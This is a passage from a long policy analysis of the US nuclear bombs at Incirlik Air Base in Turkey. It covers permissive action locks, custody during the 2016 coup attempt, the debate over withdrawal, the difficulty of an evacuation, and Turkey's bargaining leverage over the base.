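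The locks came out of a worry about allies. Around 1960 the United States was placing nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe, and five members of Congress visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see how it guarded them. Chet Holifield, who led the group, sent the findings to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961 in a letter from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961). He drew Kennedy's attention to the American Jupiter missile bases in Italy and Turkey, and to the danger of an accidental or unauthorised detonation under what he called the "fictional" custody system. American law required American custody, but the committee thought that in practice the United States and the host countries held some of the weapons jointly. He also said the group had suggestions for making the weapons much safer against accidents and unauthorised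 use.

The new administration took up the subject quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, an index of presidential security directives, lists two relevant directives for 6 April 1961, one on the deployment of missiles to Turkey and the other on the security of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use.

Kennedy made the main decision fourteen months later. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), dated 6 June, he committed the government to buying "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which also covered weapons based in Britain and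 those for carrier aircraft in European waters. The programme received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

Wiesner's memorandum, attached to the directive, is unusually clear about what such a lock could and could not do. He listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

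- to stop a single deranged person from setting off a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirement of American control
- to prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority, in a crisis or in battle
- to make sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force

Wiesner thought the equipment then available would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by the troops holding the weapons. But he told Kennedy that it could not fully achieve the last aim. That would take further development to make a weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to get around the lock.

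The locks were meant to stop people like Van, an allied officer acting against his own government at a base with American bombs. If the Turkish government had seized the site, it would have been the kind of foreign power covered by Wiesner's last aim. Designers had more than fifty years after 1962 to close that gap, and Rofer mentions that a modern lock may wreck the weapon after several wrong codes. Whether the bombs at Incirlik had this feature is not public.

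Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the combination, including the American custodial officer beside the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, but the lock would protect less against someone who captured the whole site. None of the writers cited here says where the codes for the Incirlik bombs were held in 2016.

### When the host is the intruder

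Jeffrey Lewis, a non-proliferation specialist who took the other side of the *New York Times* debate, accepted that the protections were real. But Schneidmiller quotes him as objecting that nobody designed them to stop a host nation from seizing the weapons: "They can buy time, but that is all."

Delaying intruders is useful only if reinforcements can arrive in time, and a host state can block them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intruders need three hours to remove a bomb and American reinforcements need two hours to arrive, so custody holds. If the host then closes the airspace and blocks the roads, so that reinforcements need ten hours, custody fails even though the fences and locks haven't changed. A host can also send far more attackers than a terrorist group could. Even a tenth of the 7,000 troops and police reported at the gates on 30 July would have outnumbered the 130 dedicated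 guards by about five to one.

Turkey closed its airspace and the base's gates that month, and Cook said in a statement on 16 July that US officials were working with the Turks to restart flights. James Stavridis, a former commander of NATO forces in Europe, wrote that the United States would need Turkey's "full cooperation" to protect its forces and equipment fully. In an emergency, the United States could have ignored the closure and flown troops in, but they might have had to fight Turkish air defences on the way.

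The reassuring assessments mostly leave out an attack by Turkish government forces. Rofer states that she cannot fully address one, partly because the facts are classified, so her verdict that the coup attempt posed "not much" danger applies to thieves who exploit confusion. In Woolf's scenario, American and NATO forces chase the intruder, but the nearest NATO forces to Incirlik are Turkish, and the chase would be very different if they were the attackers. Later, in The National Interest's *Turkey’s Nuclear Bluff Unsettles Neighbors*, Cirincione grants that the operation would not be trivial but sees "no question" that Turkish forces could overrun the base and take the bombs. He also thought that Turkey had technicians skilled enough to work on the locks.

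Schake replies that an attack on the site would be an attack on the United States. Turkish soldiers would have to kill American ones, and Turkey would then face the American military with, at best, some bombs that it could not yet use. It would also almost certainly lose its place in NATO in all but name. In 2019 a senior American official told the *New York Times*, in a comment repeated by the Federation of American Scientists, that merely flying the bombs out would mark "the de facto end of the Turkish-American alliance", and an armed seizure would do far more damage.

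The reply does not change *D* or *R*. If Turkey attacked in strength and kept reinforcements out, the guards would probably still lose the site. Schake gives a reason to expect that no Turkish government would begin such an attack, and the government's conduct in 2016 supports her argument. It had a pretext, because its ministers were accusing Washington of backing the coup, and it had cut the power and closed the gates. Yet it reopened the airspace after about a day, and on 18 July Cook was citing Turkish support as a reason for confidence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, James later told an audience that relations with Turkish troops on the base had been no problem during the coup attempt.

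Deterrence of this kind works on a government that commands its own forces and expects to be in power next year. It would have meant much less to Van, who faced life in prison if the coup failed. But delay works well against a rebel officer, who has few men and little time. Because the two protections cover different opponents, the case for American custody is stronger than either Lewis's objection or Rofer's list of barriers would suggest. Neither protection works well against an opponent who is strong enough to hold the surrounding area for weeks and too desperate to care about retaliation. Kristensen described how Erdoğan's purge could produce such an opponent by setting parts of the Turkish military fighting each other, and how the fighting could spread into the base.

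### What July 2016 tested

The crisis tested some of the preparations around the weapons. The base went to the military's highest alert level, the guards worked through a week without commercial power, and the Pentagon drew up orders to evacuate American family members but dropped the orders when the coup collapsed. The crisis also showed that a Turkish commander could turn against his government without Americans and Turks on the base fighting each other.

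The coup attempt did not test the fences, vaults or locks, because nobody is known to have tried them. Nor did the United States have to bring in reinforcements against Turkish resistance. *D* and *R* are therefore as unknown as before, and "custody held" is true only in the limited sense that nobody challenged it. The defences may have deterred the plotters. More likely, the plotters had no interest in the bombs, since they planned to take over the state in a single night and needed tanker aircraft for that.

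The lack of public reports of an intrusion leaves some doubt about whether one occurred, because the United States does not acknowledge the weapons and might well have kept quiet about a minor one. Turkish prosecutors had less reason to protect Van. They reconstructed his night almost hour by hour, and the main charges listed in the Turkish press include nothing about the American vaults. Young (2016) conceded that there may have been "no direct threat" to the weapons in *Turkey Wrap*, a round-up of the debate for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wanted the deployment reconsidered.

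The coup attempt was also short. Yıldırım declared it over about fifteen hours after the first tankers took off, and from then on the government controlled the ground around the base. A report by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called it "an unanswerable question" whether the United States could have kept control of the weapons through a long civil conflict in Turkey (quoted in DW's *Removing nukes from Turkey*, 2016).

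## The case that the bombs should have left Turkey

The Stimson Center report *B61 Life Extension Program* (Blechman and Heeley, 2016) recommended removing all American tactical nuclear bombs from Europe immediately. Blechman and Heeley thought the risk of terrorists or other hostile forces seizing one was particularly serious in Turkey. For weeks before the report appeared, other specialists had been calling for the bombs to leave Turkey.

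Most of those who wanted the bombs removed did not claim that anyone had come close to taking one. Reif (2017) wrote in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey Raise Alarm* that they thought theft was not imminent but the risk of keeping the weapons in Turkey had grown significantly. They argued that the locks only delay a thief, that the bombs had little military use at a base without aircraft to carry them, that a longer conflict might have ended differently, and that evacuation is hardest when it is most needed.

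Jeffrey Lewis made the best-known early case for removing the bombs in *America's Nukes Aren't Safe in Turkey Anymore* (2016), published two days after the coup collapsed. He noted that the Pentagon had already moved families out of Incirlik because of terrorist threats. In April, two members of a Turkish right-wing group had tried to throw a sack over an American airman's head about a kilometre from the weapons' perimeter. Now a Turkish official was hinting that Washington had helped the plotters. Lewis asked why the bombs were in Turkey at all. No aircraft there could deliver them, so he called Incirlik "a glorified storage depot". In a passage that Young quotes, he suggested that the United States could find a more stable place for a depot, or bring the weapons home at once, as it had done with its weapons in Greece in 2001. Rofer thought the coup attempt had put the bombs in little danger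 but still found Lewis's case for removing them compelling.

### Locks that only delay

Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO forces in Europe in the late 1990s, told the Los Angeles Times that week that the locks would make a captured bomb as useless as a block of concrete. Robert Peurifoy, a retired engineer who had designed the first such controls for weapons in Europe, thought they might only slow a terrorist down: "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud." He added that it might not happen overnight, but it would not take too long.

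Peurifoy knew the early locks first-hand, but the bombs at Incirlik had more modern ones, and he gave no figure for how long those would last. Pomper (2019), in *Given tensions with Erdogan, is it really Wise for the U.S*, warned that even if the lock holds, Turkey could, with enough time, use a bomb's nuclear material to spread radiation without a nuclear explosion.

Frank's argument in *Let's Talk Turkey* (2020) is better because it does not depend on the locks being weak. He accepted that a lot would have to go wrong before anyone could use a stolen bomb, but he thought safeguards should protect against unforeseeable events. In his view, anyone who has to wonder whether a lock will hold during a coup has already taken too much risk.

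As an invented example, suppose that guards, vaults and locks would fail in one serious crisis out of 100. A base that has such a crisis once in 1,000 years would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a bomb each year. With the same safeguards, the yearly chance would be 1 in 2,000 at a base that has a crisis every 20 years. So Woolf's judgement that a thief's chance of success was "extremely low" does not settle whether the bombs should have stayed.

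Putting real numbers into the calculation is difficult. Frank used CoupCast, a statistical model that estimates a country's coup risk from political and economic conditions. Its estimate for Turkey rose from about 2010 and peaked in late 2019. But Frank conceded that the divisions within an army that lead to a coup are nearly impossible to foresee.

### Bombs without aircraft

Even a small risk is hard to justify if the weapons serve no purpose. Blechman and Heeley quote James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote in 2012 that the military utility of tactical nuclear weapons was "practically nil". He said they had no assigned missions in any war plan and stayed in Europe only for political reasons. This applied to every base in Europe, but Incirlik had the added problem that American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs.

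Aaron Stein, a Turkey analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in *Nuclear Weapons in Turkey are Destabilizing* (2016) that this arrangement was dangerous in itself. He explained that Turkey had let its pilots' nuclear certification lapse to save money. Its F-16s could still carry a B61, but in a war they would escort American aircraft instead. The American aircraft would have to arrive during a crisis, in full view of Russian intelligence and commercial satellites. Moscow might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and hit Incirlik first, with cruise missiles that could reach it in minutes.

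Such a deployment would be easy to misread. After Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 in late 2015, a dozen American F-15s went to Incirlik to patrol the border with Turkish jets. Their purpose was to reassure Turkey, but the F-15 is also certified to carry the B61. Stein wanted to move the bombs to European bases that already had suitable aircraft, so that no aircraft would have to fly in to collect them. His argument does not depend on the coup attempt and would apply equally to a stable Turkey.

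Kori Schake, who had defended American custody, argued in a passage Young quotes that the bombs serve political, military and economic purposes, because nuclear weapons make wars between the countries that have them unwinnable. That supports NATO having a nuclear deterrent, but it does not show that any of it has to be at Incirlik, since the United States can also threaten retaliation with submarines, silo-based missiles and long-range bombers. Her point about political purposes is harder to dismiss, and most later objections to withdrawal build on it.

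### If the conflict had lasted longer

In an August 2016 op-ed for the *Los Angeles Times*, also published by NTI as *Let’s Get Our Nuclear Weapons Out of Turkey*, Steve Andreasen compared Incirlik to the American embassy in Tehran. Andreasen had directed defence policy and arms control on Bill Clinton's National Security Council staff. Iranian militants overran the embassy in February 1979, but the United States regained control within hours. The Carter administration considered closing the embassy but kept it open. In October Carter let the exiled shah into the United States, and days later Iranians stormed the embassy again and took hostages, beginning a crisis that lasted 444 days. Andreasen concluded that a government should remove a vulnerable target after the first warning.

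He then asked what would have happened if the Turkish commander had told the troops around the perimeter to turn their guns on the Americans guarding the bombs. He asked the same about a crowd that blamed Washington for the coup, and about an attack by the Islamic State. Some of this was close to what happened, since Van commanded the Turkish troops at the base that night and protesters marched on Incirlik. Schake gave an assurance that American troops would defend the weapons ferociously. Andreasen replied that a president should ask, "Why would I or any American president take that risk?"

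The comparison with Tehran is imperfect, because Iran's new rulers came to support the hostage-takers, while the Turkish government in 2016 was still an ally and was putting down a revolt. But the case for removing the bombs is in one way stronger than the case for closing the embassy was, because the bombs could have deterred Russia without being in Turkey, while an embassy has to be in the country to do its work.

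A longer conflict would also have given people more reason to try to seize the bombs. Frank saw no obvious motive for seizing them in a coup, but suggested that plotters might use them to bargain. Officers who expect to win or lose by morning have little time to bargain, but in a civil war lasting months, either side could gain much more from holding the bombs.

### Getting the bombs out

Clark answered that the United States could remove the weapons quickly if the situation deteriorated. Kristensen was less confident, and in his 2019 appeal for the Federation of American Scientists he urged Washington to withdraw them "before they have to be evacuated under fire". A coup or a break with Ankara would make an evacuation urgent, but it would also put the necessary airspace, runway and roads under the control of people who might not cooperate. An evacuation plan should therefore be judged by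 how likely it is to work in those emergencies.

An evacuation in the week of 16 July would have started with an order from Washington. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear who had the authority to give that order, although the president would probably have made the decision. The plans for an emergency withdrawal are highly classified.

Next, the Air Force would have needed aircraft. Its only unit qualified to fly nuclear weapons is the 4th Airlift Squadron, which operates C-17 transports from a base in Washington state. Pomper puts a B61 at roughly 700 pounds, so 50 of them would weigh about 16 tonnes, and one C-17 can lift several times that. The number of bombs the Air Force would load onto one aircraft is not public. Turkey had no control over any of this, but the flight from Washington state would have taken about twelve hours.

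Turkey controlled the air route to Incirlik, since it had closed its airspace on Saturday. A transport approaching over the Mediterranean would have crossed Turkish land for only a few minutes, but it would still have had to land on a Turkish runway, which soldiers could have blocked with a few parked vehicles. The prime minister was ordering the bombing of the Akıncı runway that morning, and government forces might well have fired on an unannounced transport heading for Incirlik.

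Loading the bombs onto aircraft would have exposed them. Kristensen studied satellite images from December 2017 and March 2019 that show either real weapons movements or practice for them. A C-17 stands outside the gate of the inner perimeter, surrounded by armoured vehicles and guards. In the 2017 images, a column escorts what may be a weapons trailer through the gate and across the tarmac to the aircraft's open ramp. During a real evacuation, the guards would have had to protect the vaults, the convoy and the aircraft at the same time. Pomper also mentions convoys by land or sea, but these would have had to use the main gates, which Turkey closed on Saturday.

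Finally, as Pomper points out, the Turkish government would have had to help remove the bombs, or at least not interfere. Its ministers accused the United States of backing the coup, and Washington would have been asking to take the bombs out because it no longer trusted Turkey to host them. Ankara might have agreed, refused or demanded Gülen's extradition in return. There is no public evidence that Washington asked.

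Turkey could therefore have stopped an evacuation in several ways on Saturday, when the danger was most obvious. From Sunday the airspace was open and the main obstacle was political. The critics' argument holds for roughly one day of the July 2016 crisis, which is less than they suggest. But the airspace reopened because the government won quickly, and in a longer conflict both sides might have wanted to keep it closed.

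Instead of evacuating the bombs, American forces could have disabled them in place, according to Pomper. They could have destroyed electrical components or set off the conventional explosive without causing a nuclear explosion. In the worst case, they could have blown up the weapons or the facilities. Turkey could not have prevented this as easily as it could have stopped a transport plane. But it could have contaminated an ally's base, and a president would probably have hesitated until very late. According to Kristensen, inspections in 2014 and 2017 reportedly included evacuation drills. Turkey had presumably given permission to fly, so the drills would have tested the crews and vehicles more than Turkey's willingness to allow an evacuation.

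### What withdrawal might have cost

Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, warned in the *Los Angeles Times* that calling Turkey too unstable for nuclear weapons would raise the question of whether it could be trusted as an ally at all. Pomper saw a risk that Turkey would interpret the weapons' withdrawal as an attempt to push it out of NATO and would move closer to Russia.

The evidence on how Turkey would have reacted to the bombs' removal is mixed. Stein recalls that Ankara strongly objected when Washington gave up the Jupiter missiles in Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis. The mood seems to have changed by December 2009, when Lewis met two officials of Turkey's ruling party and then wrote a blog post with the headline that Ankara did not need NATO's nuclear weapons (collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Bombspotting*). In 2017 the pro-government newspaper *Daily Sabah*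 published an article, reposted by Proto Thema (2017), that called it worrying that NATO's strength might depend on a few outdated bombs. The newspaper does not speak for the government, but the article does not suggest that Ankara was attached to the bombs. Stein proposed offering Turkey something else in their place, such as missile defences.

Allies further east might also have seen a withdrawal as a loss of American commitment while Russia was threatening them. Defense One's *Hey, NATO, Let's Move Those 50 US Thermonuclear Weapons Out of Turkey* (2017) dismissed this concern with a guess that no member of NATO would doubt American resolve and that some might be relieved. Blechman and Heeley suggested, more practically, that long-range American bombers could occasionally visit European bases as reassurance. James Townsend, who had handled NATO policy at the Pentagon under Obama, told Reif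 that the United States should not change NATO's nuclear posture on its own unless Russia gave something in return.

Withdrawal might also have encouraged opponents of the bombs in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In August 2017 Martin Schulz, the Social Democrats' candidate for German chancellor, promised to push for the bombs' removal from Germany. Kristensen answered the concern about other hosts by noting that they had kept US bombs after the United States withdrew those in Greece in 2001 and those in England about five years later. Both precedents help the critics' case, but neither withdrawal followed a public quarrel with the host, as one from Turkey would have.

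Other European bases had enough room for the bombs, but moving them there would have required another government's approval. Kristensen counted 96 empty places in active vaults in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and space for another 100 bombs in inactive vaults at Lakenheath in England. Aviano in Italy had vaults and two squadrons of nuclear-capable F-16s, according to an earlier Federation of American Scientists article, so it would have suited Stein's plan. But Kristensen expected public and parliamentary opposition to stop any of these countries from taking more bombs, and thought the weapons would more likely return to the United States. That would have avoided the need to find a new host, but would not have satisfied allies who wanted the weapons to stay in Europe.

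Perhaps the most serious risk of withdrawing the bombs was that Turkey might build its own nuclear weapons. In 2019 Erdoğan wondered aloud whether Turkey should leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to acquire any. According to Pomper, American officials had long feared that a withdrawal could encourage him to act on such talk. American bombs were still in Turkey when Erdoğan raised the idea, so their presence did not stop him from considering it. It may still have made a Turkish bomb seem less necessary, but nobody can test that without removing the American ones.

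### The 2019 review and why the bombs stayed

American officials had apparently discussed evacuating nuclear weapons from Turkey long before 2016. Frank describes a memorandum that a congressional committee's staff wrote in December 1960, seven months after a successful Turkish coup. The staff claimed that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had twice almost ordered the weapons out. Norstad later suggested that they had misread a routine review of contingency plans.

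The 2019 review followed Turkey's invasion of northern Syria that October, during which Turkish artillery fired at or near American special forces. The *New York Times* reported that State Department and Energy Department officials had reviewed plans for evacuating the bombs. Pomper instead refers to Pentagon officials, and says the Defense and Energy departments began planning to remove the bombs after the coup attempt but did not carry out the plan. Kristensen had heard of several reviews since 2016 and a lively internal debate. In November 2017, Reif found no sign that the United States or NATO's military command had seriously considered withdrawal. These accounts can all be right if the planning was secret.

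The official who warned the *New York Times* that flying the bombs out would end the alliance also said they had essentially become Erdoğan's hostages. The New Republic objected that the bombs were not literally hostages, because the US Air Force still had custody of them. It also argued that they could not save a relationship that was already failing.

Washington has never publicly explained why it kept the bombs in Turkey, and its policy of not confirming where they are makes an explanation unlikely. Kristensen blames tradition, Cold War thinking and bureaucratic inertia, and says that officials resisted withdrawal by insisting that things were not as bad as they looked. He doubted that the Pentagon would approve sending nuclear weapons to Incirlik if none were there already. NATO had also renewed its emphasis on nuclear sharing at a summit in Warsaw days before the coup attempt. Pomper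 notes that Trump's public assurance in 2019 that the weapons were secure made a quiet removal harder to arrange.

A simpler explanation is that withdrawing the bombs would have caused an immediate quarrel with Turkey, while leaving them carried a small risk of disaster later. A president who expects the crisis to pass has little reason to choose the quarrel.

Replacing the older bombs would have been a less conspicuous way to remove them. *The New Republic* noted that the weapons at Incirlik were due to go back to the United States for an upgrade anyway, so Washington could have brought them home without sending new ones. If the 2025 estimate of 20 to 30 bombs is right, it did not fully do so. As for the rumour that the bombs had gone to Romania, Lewis (2016), in *Russia’s Nuclear Paranoia Fuels Its Nuclear Propaganda*, traced it to an anonymous question put to a former Romanian president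 and thought it was most likely Russian propaganda.

### Missiles over southern Turkey in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 brought a different threat to the base. Turkey reported that NATO defences shot down Iranian ballistic missiles in or near its airspace on 4, 9, 13 and 30 March, with the 13 March interception near Incirlik. The United States closed its consulate in Adana after the 9 March interception. Hürriyet Daily News' *İncirlik air base is Turkish, not American* reported that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Erdoğan the missiles had not come from Iran.

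Some media reports said Incirlik was the target, but this is unconfirmed. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, repeated the claim with the caveat "if the reports are accurate". A missile's course towards southern Turkey does not show what it was aimed at, and the region had other possible targets.

The interceptions give the critics a new argument, because guards and locks cannot stop a missile. A conventional warhead is very unlikely to set off a nuclear explosion, but it could damage the vaults or cut the runway needed to evacuate the bombs. The attacks also strengthen the case for reassuring Turkey, which relied on NATO to shoot the missiles down. NATO sent an extra Patriot air defence battery to Malatya in eastern Turkey and promised another for the south. This resembles the compensation Stein suggested in 2016, except that Turkey received it without an announced withdrawal of the bombs.

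During the crisis, Turkish officials stressed that Incirlik was theirs. A military statement reported in TRT World's *Incirlik Air Base remains under full Turkish control, military statement says* said that foreign personnel and equipment were there with Turkey's knowledge and approval. The statement did not mention nuclear weapons, but on this view an American flight to evacuate them would also need Turkish approval.

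Turkey's own nuclear ambitions were also under discussion. In February, before the interceptions, Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan had warned that an Iranian bomb could start a regional arms race, according to the encyclopedia article *Turkey and weapons of mass destruction*. By September, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, had published *Turkey’s Nuclear Ambitions in the Post-Iran War Environment*. If Ankara becomes more interested in a bomb, the fear that withdrawing American weapons would encourage it to build one will carry more weight than in 2016, but so will the worry about leaving those weapons on Turkish soil.

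Calls for removal have continued. In August 2026 Douglas Macgregor, a retired US Army colonel, said he had advised Trump to take the bombs out of Turkey, according to Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'li albaydan Trump'a Türkiye'deki nükleer silahlar için tavsiye*. There is no public sign that Trump intends to do so. In May the 39th Air Base Wing, still based at Incirlik, received the American and Turkish ambassadors to NATO for a joint tour, according to DVIDS's *U.S. and Turkish Ambassadors to NATO visit Incirlik Air Base* (2026). In June NATO agreed to modernise its nuclear capabilities and strengthen its nuclear planning, according to Cumhuriyet's *NATO nükleer planını yeniliyor* (2026).

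## The case that Turkey held the stronger hand

The Turkish government's account of July 2016 hardly mentions the US nuclear weapons. In that account, officers at a Turkish base were helping to bomb the Turkish capital, the government closed the base to stop them, and the Americans there were guests who had to accept the closure. This account supports a broader claim that Turkey had more bargaining power, because it showed within hours that it could stop American operations at Incirlik, while control of the weapons gave Washington nothing it could use in return.

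### Permission and "the last say"

Turkish officials stated their position most fully in January 2017, during a dispute over Syria. Turkish troops were trying to take al-Bab from the Islamic State, and the American-led coalition, which flew from Incirlik, was not giving them the air support they wanted. On 5 January Erdoğan's spokesman, İbrahim Kalın, said Turkey always had the right to close the base because it owned the base and was sovereign there. The next day Defence Minister Fikri Işık said in a television interview that the foreign forces "are there with Turkey's permission", that Turkey would consider closing the base if it saw its national interests at stake, and that "Turkey has the last say." Daily Sabah printed both officials' statements in the same article as the Defence Ministry's radar evidence on the tankers.

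The legal position mostly supports this case. Zanotti and Thomas (2016), in a Congressional Research Service report from the month after the coup attempt, write that all the bases the United States uses in Turkey are under Turkish sovereignty. They add that Turkey can cancel American access to Incirlik with three days' notice, while ending the 1980 basing agreement takes three months' notice. The shorter period probably applies to permission for operations such as the bombing of Syria, though they don't name the clause. American officials used similar language. *US personnel in Turkey safe, Pentagon spokesman says* (Cronk, 2016), an article for the Defense Department's news service, calls the coalition a tenant at the base.

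None of the accounts cited here mentions any notice in July 2016. A government under attack from its own air force could hardly have waited three days, and self-defence is a good justification for closing the airspace on the first morning. The tankers had landed, but Van was still in command and could have sent up more. Closing the airspace to all military aircraft meant the government did not have to work out which side each one was on. Self-defence is a weaker justification for the long power cut that followed.

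Turkish officials have sometimes claimed more than the law gives them. In March 2026 the armed forces said that Turkish authorities were in charge of all security at Incirlik, according to TRT World. Mesut Casin, a professor of international law who has advised Erdoğan on foreign policy, went further in TRT World's *How Türkiye retains full control over Incirlik Air Base in Adana* (2026), saying that Turkish command controlled every aircraft there. He compared Turkey's position with that of Britain, Italy, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, which have all hosted American nuclear bombs. Turkey owns the land, but according to Woolf, American forces were responsible for security around the vaults.

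### Why many Turks suspected the Americans

The main reason was Gülen, whom the government accused of directing the coup and who had lived in the United States since 1999. Zanotti and Thomas also mention Washington's historical closeness to the Turkish military, which had overthrown governments before. On 16 July, just after the fighting ended, John Kerry warned that a wide purge would be "a great challenge" to Erdoğan's relations with Europe, NATO and the United States. Many Turks, including some who normally opposed Erdoğan, may have expected solidarity from the West and were annoyed by the criticism.

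American officials then added to the suspicion. General Joseph Votel, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that the purge of Turkish officers might harm military cooperation. On 29 July Erdoğan responded that the United States was siding with the plotters, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says no U.S. military support for Turkey coup* (2016). VOA reported that a Turkish newspaper had accused John Campbell, a retired American general who had led NATO forces in Afghanistan, of organising the coup.

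Events at Incirlik seemed to support these accusations. The plotters' tankers had taken off from a base where Americans were stationed, and Van had visited the American commander that morning, reportedly to ask for asylum. Özdemir also testified that an officer he took for Colonel Walker was in Van's vehicle three hours earlier.

The US government denied any part in the coup. Obama called the accusations "unequivocally false" on 22 July, and Cook called them absurd. Votel said in a U.S. Central Command (2016) statement that reports of his involvement were "unfortunate and completely inaccurate". Dunford dismissed the story about Campbell. But the Americans moved some way towards Turkey's view of who was responsible. In August their ambassador, John Bass, spoke of the "apparent involvement of a large number" of Gülen's supporters.

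The denials prove little, because a guilty government would have issued them too. The evidence for complicity is also thin. Tankers taking off from a tanker base would not have alerted anyone to a coup. Özdemir's identification of Walker was weak, and in the testimony printed by Hürriyet Daily News it is Van who confronts the pilot. Van's morning visit could have been a meeting between conspirators, but he could as easily have been a defeated officer trying to escape. The reported refusal of asylum fits the second explanation better, although a foreign sponsor might also have abandoned a man who had failed. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* quotes a Pentagon official who complained that night that his usual Turkish contacts "just aren't picking up the phone".

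Turkey's treatment of Walker is better evidence than any of this. He stayed at Incirlik until 3 June 2017, when he handed over to David Eaglen. A government that believed he had helped to bomb its parliament would hardly have let him run the American side of the base for another ten months. Ankara may have wanted to avoid a confrontation, but none of the accounts cited here mentions even a request to replace him.

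### What the American keys did not cover

The plotters needed tankers, a runway and a commander willing to use both. They did not need the bombs, so withholding the bombs' codes would not have stopped them. The tankers were American-built, but they belonged to Turkey, had Turkish crews and had nothing like a permissive action link, the coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of the bombs. The Americans at Incirlik could have stopped the flights only by blocking the runway or opening fire, which would have meant taking sides in a Turkish conflict before anyone knew who was winning. Some of their own aircraft were also still in the air and needed somewhere to land.

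The bombs were no use as a threat either, because nobody would have believed that the United States might drop one in a Turkish power struggle. Washington did have some influence as Turkey's arms supplier, but withholding weapons takes years to weaken an air force, and the coup attempt lasted less than a day. The United States took such a step in July 2019, when it removed Turkey from the programme that builds the F-35 fighter because Turkey had bought S-400 air defence missiles from Russia.

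The Americans reportedly refused Van asylum on the ground that Incirlik was Turkish soil, which was the Turkish government's own argument. Taking him in would also have achieved little. Turkey had closed the gates and the airspace, so he could not have gone further than the American buildings, and his presence there would have given Ankara its best evidence of American complicity in the coup.

This supports the view that Turkey held the stronger hand during the coup. American custody of the bombs gave Washington no say in who won or in when the base could resume operations. But the dispute in July 2016 was about flights from Incirlik, which Turkey could stop whenever it liked. Turkey still had no way to arm a B61, so the case does not show that control of the land outweighs control of the weapons in general.

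### What Turkey asked for and what it got

A host that threatens to close a base will win a concession only if its guest would lose more from the closure than from the concession. The guest must also believe that the host would accept its own losses from closing the base. After July 2016, Turkey repeatedly used access to Incirlik to put pressure on Washington, with mixed results.

The Americans made the first request, for continued access to the base, and Dunford obtained it on his visit of 1 August. Lee (2016), in *U.S. joint chiefs chairman visits Turkey with anti-coup message*, called it the most senior American visit since the coup attempt. In return Turkey received a public gesture, and the exchange probably worked because this required very little of Washington. Dunford went to the bombed parliament building before his meetings and condemned the coup "in the strongest terms", according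 to Hürriyet Daily News' *US top soldier strongly condemns coup attempt in Turkey*. He told reporters he had deliberately avoided detailed discussions with General Akar.

Turkey's largest demand was Gülen's extradition. On 2 August, the day Dunford visited Incirlik, Erdoğan said that waiting six months or a year for it was "simply intolerable". Obama had already offered help with the investigation, and later that month the State Department confirmed that it had received a formal extradition request. But the request concerned alleged offences from before the coup attempt, and Turkey may still have been preparing its documents on the coup itself. Extradition also has to go through the American courts, so Obama could not simply have traded Gülen for use of the base. Gülen was still at his retreat in Pennsylvania in May 2024 (Zanotti and Thomas, 2024, *Turkey (Türkiye)*), and he died that October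 without being extradited.

In January 2017 Turkey demanded air support at al-Bab. Foreign Minister Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu asked what purpose the coalition served at Incirlik if it would not help Turkey in that battle. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey ‘questions’ US use of İncirlik air base* reports that he spoke of a "confidence crisis" and blamed it partly on the handling of Gülen's case and partly on American arms for the YPG, a Syrian Kurdish militia that Turkey regards as a terrorist organisation. According to Turkish Minute, a columnist close to the government wrote that the cabinet, at its first meeting of the year, had debated ending American access to the base.

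Turkish officials softened the threat almost immediately. Çavuşoğlu said closing the base was "not on our agenda for now", according to TRT World's *Turkey asserts 'right' to close key base for coalition* (2017). Kalın said no urgent assessment was under way, according to AFP's *Turkey asserts 'right' to close key base for coalition*. In footage from Reuters' *Turkey criticises lack of NATO air support in Syria's al-Bab* (2017), Işık added that the two countries had a long-standing alliance and should solve their problems through talks. The Pentagon replied that it appreciated the access and looked forward to keeping it. Oakford (2017), writing for the monitoring group Airwars, reported that by 18 January Turkey had called in Russian airstrikes at al-Bab and blamed this on Washington's refusal to help. These accounts do not show whether the threat brought more American support later.

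In 2018 a group of pro-government lawyers asked the chief public prosecutor in Adana for a warrant to search the base, a temporary halt to all flights from it, and the arrest of American officers they accused of helping the coup. Exiled Turkish journalists found the 60-page complaint, and Rempfer reported on it in Air Force Times. The journalists described the lawyers' association as a front for senior Turkish officials, but they oppose the government, so the claim needs some caution. They also suggested that the complaint was a response to sanctions the United States had imposed days earlier on two Turkish ministers over the detention of an American pastor.

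The complaint named Walker and Trucksa, but also Eaglen, who took over from Walker almost eleven months after the coup attempt. US European Command said that none of the people named was still at Incirlik and denied any American involvement. None of the accounts cited here reports that a prosecutor granted the search, the flight ban or the arrests. The case shows how a host state's legal system could threaten a foreign force without a formal demand from the government, though there is no sign that Turkey gained anything from it.

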